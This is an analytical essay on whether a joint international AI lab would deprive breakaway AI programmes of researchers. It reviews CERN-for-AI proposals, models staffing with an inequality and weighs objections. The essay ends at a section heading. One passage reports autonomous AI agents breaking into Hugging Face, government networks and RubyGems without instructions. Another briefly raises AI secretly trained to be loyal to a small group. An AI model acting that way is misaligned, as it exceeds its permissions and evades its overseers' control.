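# Would a joint international AI lab starve rogue AI programmes of talent?

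## What a joint AI lab is, and what counts as rogue development

A joint AI lab is a laboratory for advanced artificial intelligence that several governments fund and oversee together. Nobody has yet built one at the frontier of the field, where private companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to produce the most capable systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, pools money and expertise for research beyond the means of any single country, according to Chatham House.

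One argument supporters give for a joint lab is that if it employed a large share of the world's most skilled AI researchers (talent concentration), anyone trying to build dangerous AI elsewhere would run short of staff. This is the brain drain argument. Its strength depends first on what sort of lab supporters have in mind, because people use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different institutions.

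### Why people want a joint lab

Much of the case for a joint lab is that it would reduce racing between developers. A company or government that slows down to test its systems falls behind rivals that don't. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect the geopolitical rewards of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it properly, and note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. Developers who worked in one lab would have no reason to race each other, although they might still race those who stayed out.

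Harm from AI also crosses borders. Ho and colleagues note that systems that can speed up drug discovery can also reinvent dangerous chemicals, so a country with strict rules at home remains exposed to accidents and misuse abroad. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, checking compliance with an agreement will probably require several countries to work together.

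Neither point strictly requires a laboratory. A treaty and an inspectorate could address both, which is roughly what Scholefield and colleagues recommend. Cost, however, favours building a lab together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo whose lead drafter works at Oxford's AI governance initiative, gives projections in which the cost of the world's most expensive training run rises from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any mid-sized country could sustain such a programme alone on its own hardware without putting its economy on a war footing.

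### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best in existence. To make one, developers use specialised chips to process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the data well. They then train it further on examples written by experts and on tasks with checkable answers to make it useful.

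The work needs compute, the computing power of those chips, which is very unevenly spread. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world AI capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The work also needs data, most of which is public, though expert labelling and annotation is costly and usually private. And it needs people who can design the system and keep a run of many weeks from failing. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which they pick up from colleagues and by doing the work, and would struggle to write down. Abecassis and colleagues count only compute, talent and data as core inputs. Know-how is listed separately here because researchers take it with them when they change employer, and published papers convey only part of it.

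Abecassis and colleagues think money and chips cannot fully make up for a lack of the right people. Their example is Meta, which had ample compute and data but, in their view, still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. This is an outsider's diagnosis of one company, but the brain drain argument relies on cases like it.

Someone who wants a dangerous model may not need to catch up with the frontier. According to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the compute cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Any given level of danger therefore gets cheaper to reach, even though staying at the frontier gets more expensive every year.

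### Four designs that share a label

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reports no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI, and sorts the various visions into five concepts. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. According to an AI-drafted reply to the LessWrong forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), which describes the catalogue second-hand, some people mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, some an international institute that tests models for safety, some a way to make European computing competitive, and some a joint project to build frontier models. For the question of talent, it helps to sort the proposals by what the lab would do and what everyone else could still lawfully do.

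The strictest design makes the lab the *sole legal developer* above some level of capability. Drafters usually set the level in training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. In the treaty draft by Tolga Bilge that Scholefield and colleagues review, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and no one, including the lab, could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk from 10²⁵ FLOP, so Bilge's monopoly would begin at a hundredth of that level. The proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) starts the monopoly at 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors prefer a qualitative line, a "tolerable" level of risk. A monopoly also needs enforcement. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposes both a CERN for AI, which would bring frontier training runs into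 one facility, and an inspection agency. Countries could accumulate large amounts of compute only if they signed up to verifiable safe practices.

A joint lab could instead be a *leading lab among others*, bigger or better than its rivals but without a legal monopoly. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes close to this. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the plan to his staff in October 2026. The main AI companies would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, which would remove their incentive to release ever stronger systems without adequate safeguards. Such a merger would put the lab ahead but would not by itself forbid anyone to found a competitor. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also favours merging frontier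 efforts into a single project.

The *safety research institute* would study how to make AI systems safe and leave building them to others. Marcus now favours a CERN for AI safety. Ho and colleagues describe four possible international bodies, including an AI Safety Project of this kind, which would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models. They compare this project to CERN, rather than the Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop cutting-edge AI and spread access to it. They worry that companies might not give the safety project access to their best models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the frontier labs where their work matters most.

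The last type, the *catch-up lab*, would give countries behind the frontier a model of their own. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strengths in AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* makes a similar case for Europe, with trustworthy systems as the goal. The motive is more a fear of depending on the United States or China than a fear of dangerous AI.

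The catch-up proposals also use "brain drain", but in the older and more familiar sense of a country's complaint that its researchers leave for better jobs abroad. Abecassis and colleagues hold that this drain "is reversible". Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, they write, 87 either come from or now work in countries other than the United States and China, and a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose could "call home" many of them. The figure combines people who already work in those countries with people who only grew up there, so it is weak evidence of how many would move. In the brain drain argument, the term describes an effect that supporters hope the lab would have, which is to benefit the world by deliberately drawing talent away from others.

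The argument fits a joint lab that is the sole legal developer of frontier AI. Only a monopoly makes every other frontier project a breach of the rules, and only a lab that does nearly all the permitted frontier work has an obvious use for most of the people who can do it. A leading lab with lawful rivals could have a weaker effect of the same kind, but the rivals would keep recruiting and training newcomers, and a dangerous programme could hire their staff. A safety institute competes for a narrower group of researchers, and it might make development elsewhere less careful by emptying frontier companies' safety teams. A catch-up lab spreads talent out, because it takes people from the places where talent is now concentrated and adds another centre that can build powerful AI.

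This would matter less if governments backed the strict design. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version is a new lab trying to catch up with existing companies. It says that a pause combined with a merger of all the companies would do more for safety but is probably not achievable. According to the reply beneath the post, almost nobody openly argues for the pause and merger. That seems slightly too strong, given the treaty drafts above, but those drafts come from researchers and campaigners, and no government has proposed one.

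### Breakaway programmes and rogue AI

A breakaway programme is an effort to build advanced AI outside the joint lab's rules, and rogue development is the work it does. The people who might run such programmes are in quite different staffing positions.

A state that never joined the lab can work in the open, with public money and its own universities, without breaking any promise. If the members were the United States and its allies, China would be the obvious example. If China joined too, the example might be a smaller, wealthy state. A company might keep developing AI in defiance of a member state's law, or move to a country outside the agreement. It would need investors or a patron, and employees willing to take the legal risk. A member state might send scientists to the lab while running a secret programme at home. It could not advertise for staff, but its nationals at the lab could bring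 back what they learned.

"Rogue" is a loaded word for some of these programmes. The definition depends on the joint lab's rules rather than on recklessness, so a non-member that developed AI slowly and carefully under its own laws would still count as a breakaway programme.

Rogue development also differs from rogue AI, which is an AI system that escapes human control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists failure to control powerful systems and misuse by "malicious rogue actors" as separate sources of catastrophe. Either can occur without the other. Infobae reports that during 2026 autonomous AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Australian government networks and the code repository RubyGems without explicit instructions to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a lawful company that operates openly. A secret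 state programme might build a system that obeyed it perfectly, and that obedience could be the danger. A shortage of researchers outside the joint lab would directly affect rogue development. It would affect the risk of rogue AI only to the extent that breakaway programmes would be the ones to lose control, and it would not protect against an accident inside the lab.

### Where things stand in December 2026

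No joint frontier lab exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with European Commission support. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research lab, worth more than €1 billion in its first phase, that should help "anchor" AI talent in Europe. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years, and the states plan to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year.

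These are modest sums for the frontier. A hundred million hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running day and night, whereas Abecassis and colleagues counted the equivalent of more than a million high-end Nvidia chips in the United States in October 2025. The private commitment of €160 million a year is a fraction of the $1.1 billion that they project for a single leading training run in 2026, and it includes computing time and engineering help as well as funding, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. EFAI plans to focus on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation rather than on matching the big language models. A consortium of the states will own the lab, which will hire its own researchers. It has no director yet and should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.

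In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had already used CERN's name for a different plan, to build "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. A Commission spokeswoman later told Swissinfo, in *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, that the reference was symbolic. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (2026) urges the EU to share development costs with countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The case for such ideas grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, for some weeks. Leicht had long doubted that middle powers should try to build their own frontier AI, but in *The Moonshot* (2026) he took the shutdown as evidence that no ally could rely on America's.

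Company heads lean towards inspection. In July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation, and Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body. Altman described the Demis plan to his staff in October, but he reportedly preferred an international watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of compute. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which approach to support.

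After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By November the agenda included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents, meeting in Shenzhen that month, also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. These steps help the two rivals warn each other but do not commit them to build anything together. Donald Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation"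 of AI, and his government continues to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

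## The case that a joint lab would starve breakaway programmes of talent

Written out in full, the brain drain argument runs as follows:

1. Very few people know how to build a frontier model.
2. Those people go where they find the best pay, colleagues and compute.
3. A joint lab could offer the best of all three, along with a legitimacy that no company or single government has.
4. Most of them would therefore join it, and the people left outside could not keep up.
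5. Breakaway programmes would therefore advance slowly or fail.

One advantage of recruitment is that it needs no inspectors. Governments have to find a secret data centre before they can close it, but a joint lab with good enough job offers could hire the people a secret programme would want even if nobody knew the programme existed. Researchers would also be free to choose where they work, so a democracy could defend this approach more easily than a law restricting that choice.

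### The support for each step

The easiest step in the argument to accept is that talent is scarce, because people can pick up the necessary tacit knowledge only where developers train frontier models. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, quote an estimate by compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. The estimate is three years old and is of organisations rather than people, but it implies that few employers could offer the relevant experience.

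The wish to build such systems is much more widespread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work) in 37 countries. The people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. If many groups want to build AGI but few people know how, hiring those few could make a large difference.

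Evidence also suggests that the most promising researchers move for better offers. Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* reports a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with an average citation record. The two groups differ in both career length and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from talent. These researchers were also leaving universities for companies, and a joint lab would have to compete with those companies for as long as the law let them operate.

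Legitimacy might help a joint lab compete for talent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that corporate AI projects face significant legitimacy problems after a certain stage of development because a private actor is in charge, and that a truly international lab could be an important alternative. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies a similar idea to hiring. Foreign researchers might grow nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for their own government. The note predicts that an international project would ease both worries and make staff more willing to accept burdensome security rules.

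Competing on pay looks harder. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, concedes that it is easy to imagine a public project "being outrun in the talent stakes". It proposes hiring a few famous scientists whom others want to work with, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. That might be fairly cheap, since a lab could pay a few people very well without matching company salaries for everyone.

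A legal monopoly would make recruitment even easier for the joint lab. If governments closed frontier development at OpenAI and Google, the lab would have to compete only with the breakaway programmes, early retirement and ordinary software jobs. But its success in recruiting would then be due in large part to the law, rather than to the attractions on which the argument is based.

Evidence from universities gives some support to the claim that those left outside could not keep up. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, whose results appear in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), studied the departure of AI professors from North American universities. When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of future AI entrepreneurs among students who graduated four to six years later fell by 13%. The effect was strongest at the top ten universities, among entrepreneurs with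 PhDs and in deep learning, as one would expect if the professors had been teaching students things they could not easily learn elsewhere.

Outsiders also lose access to what the departed researchers go on to discover. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that researchers publish less after moving to top firms, which removes about 1,000 AI papers a year from the public domain. A joint lab would have the same effect only if it withheld its results. If it published everything, outsiders would lose the researchers but could still use their discoveries.

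These are real losses, but 13% fewer entrepreneurs is far from a programme that can't function. Extending the finding from the loss of a few professors to the loss of most of a field is guesswork. Abecassis and colleagues blame the weak position of mid-sized countries on concentrated compute, data and model ownership as well as talent, so their account doesn't show what a shortage of people alone would do. According to Schneier's essay, teams, more than individuals, do the most consequential work in science. If so, a lab that hired away stars would do less damage to others than one that absorbed whole teams, as a merger of the existing companies would.

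### Who makes the claim

Among people who have proposed joint labs, only Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, comes close to arguing that one would starve breakaway programmes of talent, and he treats talent as one barrier among several. The Forethought note includes a threat to withhold researchers, but from the United States. The others say that their lab would recruit well, which is a much weaker claim.

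Ho and colleagues expect their AI Safety Project to recruit the world's leading experts. The Centre for Future Generations wants its European lab to bring together "the brightest minds", at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. Neither suggests that this would leave other programmes short of talent, or that such a shortage would be a benefit. EFAI, the new European lab, might even spread talent. According to Libnanews, its founders want to practise open science and foresee new companies growing out of the research.

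*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, deals with outsiders through security. It uses the highest-containment biological laboratories as a model and covers ways to stop sensitive research from leaking, along with plans for responding to global threats from advanced AI. A summary of the paper by the news site PYMNTS mentions no effect on the supply of researchers elsewhere.

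Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab they call "OpenSeek". They write that it would need to offer the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most extensive resources to get the best researchers from both countries. They count top talent as an advantage over global competitors but never argue that the competitors would run out of staff. They use "rogue AI" to mean systems that escape human control, not rogue development.

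Goldstein and Salib's plan may still need something like the brain drain argument. They reject a simple promise to share models, because either country could secretly build a better model and share the inferior one. They think a joint lab solves this, because while it remains the best in the world, both countries are at the frontier just by using its products. That holds only if neither government can secretly do better, so a secret national programme would have to be short of chips, people or both. The two governments would channel their AI investments into OpenSeek, but Goldstein and Salib don't explain what would stop one of them from holding some back. They also welcome leaks between American and Chinese colleagues, since every shared idea adds to the two countries' common knowledge. That should reduce racing, but a researcher who went home to a secret programme would take much of that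 knowledge along.

MAGIC is the strictest of these designs. Hausenloy and colleagues give only one sentence to why people would join, saying they expect exclusive access to resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding to attract the best. A footnote compares the lab to CERN and to ITER, the fusion experiment in France, which control a technology by hosting equipment that nobody else has. The comparison is only partly apt, because physicists go to CERN for its big accelerator, whereas most companies can buy AI chips. MAGIC's resources would be exclusive only because its members had forbidden everyone else to use large amounts of compute.

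Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison among the penalties for breaking them, and non-compete clauses that would stop them from working on similar AI projects after they left. The non-compete clause is the only measure in the paper meant to keep skilled people from other developers, and its value depends on whether courts would enforce it abroad. Staff would also face background checks, "lifestyle monitoring" and strict separation between groups. Selection would take into account expertise, conflicts of interest, security and national representation. These measures might protect secrets, but they would also put off some applicants and exclude others, leaving their skills outside the lab.

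Hausenloy and colleagues rely on chips to stop everyone else. Member states would require cloud companies to refuse training runs above the limit, keep track of advanced chips and deny them to countries that did not comply. They defend compute as the best point of control by comparing it with algorithms and data, but do not consider people as an alternative. Miotti and Wasil (2023) keep the same division of labour in *Taking control*, a later version of the plan. MAGIC would hire talented researchers from around the world, and would not have to race because compute would be capped globally.

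The Forethought note proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international consortium founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, eight allies would be the other founding members, and China could join later. The author lists ways these allies might persuade the United States to share control, including a threat to ban their citizens from working on AI projects based there. This is the only proposal in the group in which governments would legally bar researchers from joining a rival project. The threat would not rely on the appeal of a joint lab, which would not yet exist, and it would target the world's leading AI power. The author thinks many such threats are far from likely today but would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close.

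Once the project existed, members would need approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade. The project would contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so many researchers could join without changing employer, which would remove a large obstacle to concentrating talent. The author calls the note work in progress and does not plan to pursue this line of research.

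### Brundage's version

Brundage, writing in December 2024, argues that separate projects waste talent, because the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable system. In his view, merging the projects would put these people where they matter most and create a lead so large that small projects could not succeed even if they disregarded safety completely. The joint lab's "moat" would include compute, engineering talent, and the ability to protect its models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief would copy.

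Later in the essay, he discusses what he calls rogue projects, and distinguishes how much compute an outsider can get from how efficiently it can use that compute. He thinks China might catch up on chips within several years. But he expects the lab to have an advantage in efficiency, because it would be a "sponge" that takes in algorithmic insights from around the world and lets only some of them back out. If China were outside the lab, it would have to rely on a smaller pool of talent and whatever it could steal. So even if the two sides had equal compute, the lab might get more out of it.

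Brundage acknowledges that theft is the weak point. If everyone in the lab knew every algorithmic advance, one defector could take all of them to a competitor. He suggests separating teams so that each person knows only part of the method, which would limit the "blast radius" of any leak. The talent barrier depends on this secrecy, but he is not sure a lab could sustain it. He worries that it would cause cultural problems and make it harder for outsiders to trust the lab. If it proved unworkable, he writes, the lab might have to rely on its advantage in compute.

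Walls that stop researchers from discussing their work with each other would also make the lab less attractive to them, since good colleagues are a large part of what is supposed to draw them there. Goldstein and Salib want researchers to talk freely, while Brundage wants to restrict what they share, and it is hard to see how one lab could get the full benefit of both.

The lead Brundage describes would protect the world from a breakaway programme only if the programme had to be ahead to be dangerous. He accepts that some abilities, such as designing new biological weapons, may be dangerous once an AI reaches a certain level, however good everyone else's AI becomes. A breakaway programme could still reach that level, even if it took five years longer, though the delay would help if the lab used it to prepare defences, as Brundage hopes.

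### Is concentration enough on its own?

The strong version of the brain drain argument is that concentrating talent in a joint lab would be enough to stop breakaway programmes. Even a programme with plenty of money and chips would fail, because the people who could use them would be working elsewhere. None of the proposals above relies on this. MAGIC includes a moratorium, Intelsat for AGI includes trade penalties, and Brundage's proposal includes compute and secure weights. The strong version matters mainly because it would make a joint lab valuable even if chip controls failed.

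The modest version of the case is that concentrating talent in one lab helps controls on compute to work. It might do so in at least three ways. The simplest is that a weaker team gets less out of each chip. If, for illustration, a breakaway programme had a tenth of the lab's chips and its staff used them half as efficiently, it would have the equivalent of a twentieth of the lab's compute.

Concentrating talent in a joint lab might also make controls on compute last longer. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute limit would have to fall over time as better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will allow people to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, on widely available hardware. If most of the people who could invent these improvements worked in a lab that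 kept its results secret, outsiders would have to wait longer for them. This is an inference from the proposals, and only Brundage comes close to stating it, with the idea of a "sponge".

Third, a joint lab might make secret programmes easier to detect. Brundage suggests looking for scientists who suspiciously stop publishing, as a sign of a secret project. Intelligence agencies would find it easier to track 1,000 specialists outside the lab than 10,000, especially if the agencies already knew who those specialists were.

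However, putting the best people together should also speed up the lab's discoveries. Brundage expects progress to accelerate once the partners pool their secrets, because each company seems to have found things that others have missed. Hausenloy and colleagues also warn that methods that let smaller models match the ability of larger ones could produce much more powerful systems if someone applied them to the largest models. A leak from a joint lab could therefore be worth more to a breakaway programme than a leak from any company today. Whether concentrating talent makes chip controls last longer depends a good deal on how well the lab protects its secrets.

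### When a breakaway programme can find enough people

The disagreement over staffing is easier to pin down with a simple inequality, the staffing condition. A breakaway programme can find enough people if

s × [(1 − p) × N + R] + L ≥ n

where:

- N is the number of qualified people in the world when the lab opens;
- p is the share of them who join the lab and stay;
- R is the number of people who later qualify outside the lab;
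- s is the share of all these outsiders who would work for the breakaway programme;
- L is the number who later leave the lab for the programme;
- n is the number of people the programme needs.

The bracketed term is the number of people outside the lab, made up of newcomers and those the lab failed to hire or keep in its early years. Multiplying it by s gives the number willing to work for the programme, and L adds those who defect later.

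In an invented example, there are 10,000 qualified people, the lab hires 90% of them, 5% of those outside it would work for a breakaway programme, nobody new qualifies and nobody defects. That leaves 1,000 people outside the lab, of whom 50 are willing to join the programme. If the programme needs 150, it is starved of talent, whereas without the lab it could have found 500. But any one of the changes below would give it enough people.

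| Change to the example | People available | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 150 |
| Willing outsiders (s) rise from 5% to 15% | 150 | 150 |
| Newly qualified outsiders (R) rise from 0 to 2,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Defectors (L) rise from 0 to 100 | 150 | 150 |
| The lab's share (p) falls from 90% to 70% | 150 | 150 |
| The programme's needs (n) fall from 150 to 50 | 50 | 50 |

Smaller changes can together have the same effect. If 10% of outsiders are willing and 500 new people qualify, the programme again has the 150 people it needs.

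With no newcomers and no defectors, the lab starves the programme only if its share p is greater than 1 − n/(sN), which is 70% in the example. If 15% of outsiders were willing, the lab would need more than 90%, and if half were willing, more than 97%. If only 1% of the 10,000 were willing, the programme could find only 100 people, too few even without a joint lab. The brain drain argument therefore matters for programmes that could staff themselves today but are unpopular enough that a large employer could take most of their candidates.

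The lab would find it harder to starve a breakaway programme of talent as new people qualified. Even if it hired every qualified person when it opened and kept them all, 3,000 newcomers outside it would give the programme 150 people if 5% were willing to join. To keep the programme short of talent for years, the lab would have to keep hiring most of each new generation, or its members would have to limit who gets the training.

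Another flaw in the formula, perhaps the most serious, is that it assumes willingness to work for a breakaway programme is unrelated to who joins the lab. In the original example, the lab recruits 90% of the 500 willing people, the same share as of everyone else. But some of those 500 may be willing precisely because they dislike the lab, distrust the governments behind it or want to build AI faster than its rules allow. If none of them joined, the lab could still hire 9,000 of the other 9,500 people. That would leave 1,000 outsiders, including the same 500 candidates the programme had before. As p rose from zero to 90%, s would have risen from 5% to 50%. To starve the programme, the lab has to hire more than 350 of those 500 people, and it is hard to tell from its share of the whole field whether it has.

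Nationality can have a similar effect. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 experts live in a state that refuses to join, and the lab hires only the other 8,000. If half of the 2,000 would work for their own government, that government has 1,000 candidates, even though the joint lab employs 80% of the world's experts.

A headcount also leaves out quality, which could help either side. A lab that hired nearly everyone who had ever led a large training run might cripple a rival programme even if it still had 150 competent engineers. But one experienced leader who defected would add only one to L, and could also raise R by training newcomers.

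## The case that it would not

The brain drain argument has rarely been made in full, so hardly anyone has argued directly against it in print. The case against it draws on objections to joint labs in general and on arguments for controlling chips. Together, these cast doubt on most of the terms in the staffing condition, s × [(1 − p) × N + R] + L ≥ n, which is met when a breakaway programme can find enough people.

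### Replaceable people

A rich company or a determined state that could not get its first choices might hire less experienced people, train its own staff or outbid the lab. If less experienced people are good enough, N, the number of qualified people, is larger than the lab's supporters assume. Training raises R, the number who qualify outside the lab. High pay raises s, the share of outsiders willing to join, and may raise L by tempting people out of the lab.

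How much this matters depends on who counts as qualified. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. They reached the 5,000 figure by counting the 2,708 contributors named for six models and allowing for companies, such as Anthropic, that don't publish enough detail. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

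A joint lab could try to hire everyone if N is only the few hundred. But if N is 70,000, even a lab with 10,000 staff would leave 60,000 people outside, and a rogue programme that appealed to 1% of them would have 600 candidates. Many conference-goers have never worked on a large training run, so 70,000 is surely too high, though a programme that could train people on the job might not need them to have that experience.

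Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cite these figures to show that governments could keep track of researchers. In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team warns of "talent flight", saying that if even a few frontier researchers moved to countries outside an agreement, AI programmes there would gain disproportionately. This warning supports the brain drain argument by implying that experienced people are hard to replace, but it also implies that a handful of them could undo the work of a lab that had hired nearly everyone else.

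AI systems might also replace some of the missing people, which would lower n. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that a group using AI to automate forbidden research would usually need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. A programme with both could manage with fewer people.

### Know-how that goes home

A joint lab would teach people from many countries how to build frontier models, and it could not keep them for ever. Those who left for a breakaway programme would raise L, and they would also raise R if they taught others.

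Published versions of this worry are more about technology than people. Ho and colleagues fear that their Frontier AI Collaborative could spread dangerous systems among its members if general-purpose models prove easy to copy and misuse. They also warn that even at their AI Safety Project, some researchers might learn enough about a model's design or training to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing up information, and perhaps excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

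But shutting a state out weakens the brain drain argument, because that state keeps its own experts. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a lab led by the United States with its allies and private companies. He thinks that including an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage and theft. Admitting the adversary raises p, but it also raises the risk that visiting researchers will take the lab's methods home to a secret programme. No membership rule avoids both problems, and they are worst for the states with the most talent.

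### Chips as the better target

Some critics would say that governments should not try to control people at all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons to focus on chips. Governments can detect large clusters, because they fill big data centres and draw a lot of power. They can also deny people access to chips, measure computing power, and watch a supply chain in which a few firms dominate key steps. Belfield compares that supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

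An inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot measure or confiscate what the people in it know. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, none of which targets researchers: tracking chips, protecting model weights, and building safeguards against misuse into AI services.

On this view, the staffing condition may be correct but irrelevant, because a programme with 500 willing engineers and no chips cannot train a frontier model. A government that controlled the chips would not need to know how many engineers were willing to join. It would also struggle to find out, since people who would join a secret programme are unlikely to admit it.

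The objection goes too far if it treats researchers like the other things that are hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which any number of groups can use at once. But a researcher can usually do only one full-time job, so a joint lab that hires her deprives everyone else of her work, though not of the ideas she has already shared.

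### A joint lab that lags the companies

The brain drain argument assumes that the best people would want to join the lab. Sceptics expect governments to found a more modest lab, which would start two or three model generations behind the companies and stay that far behind. The p in the staffing condition would then be small, and the lab would barely change the number of people outside it.

Belfield supports a joint project but gives some of the reasons for doubt. By the time governments had agreed on one, companies would already have ordered the leading generation of chips, so the project would have to wait for the next. He proposes avoiding this delay by working with the leading companies rather than competing with them, and by promising early to buy the next generation.

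Security is a harder problem. Belfield expects that protecting the lab against state spies would severely harm recruitment and retention, and slow research. Governments might question staff about their finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and require approval before they travelled to conferences abroad. Staff might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones. Some government sites turn away anyone with close family in a hostile state, and a similar rule at the lab would exclude some willing researchers. The measures that would keep L low by making secrets harder to take would therefore also keep p low.

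### Who would watch the lab

The four objections above concern whether a joint lab would starve other programmes of talent. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether merging Western projects would be good overall. It finds the answer very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

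Forethought's paper has little on talent. Forethought expects a merged project to gain speed by pooling compute and lose some of that speed through bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but does not consider whether rivals would run short of researchers. On expertise, it wants more outside the project. With fewer independent experts, people might fail to notice malpractice, or to discover that someone had trained the project's AI to be secretly loyal to a small group. In the brain drain argument, a shortage of outside experts is a benefit, so a lab that caused one would need another way for qualified outsiders to check its work.

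Forethought also expects that China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal models from the merged Western project. A single Chinese project could offer local researchers better colleagues and more compute than the separate companies do now, which would raise s for the programme the West feared most. Forethought thinks a merged Western project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. It would probably protect its models better against weak thieves than against China, which has the resources to keep trying.

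### The MIRI agreement and its rules on researchers

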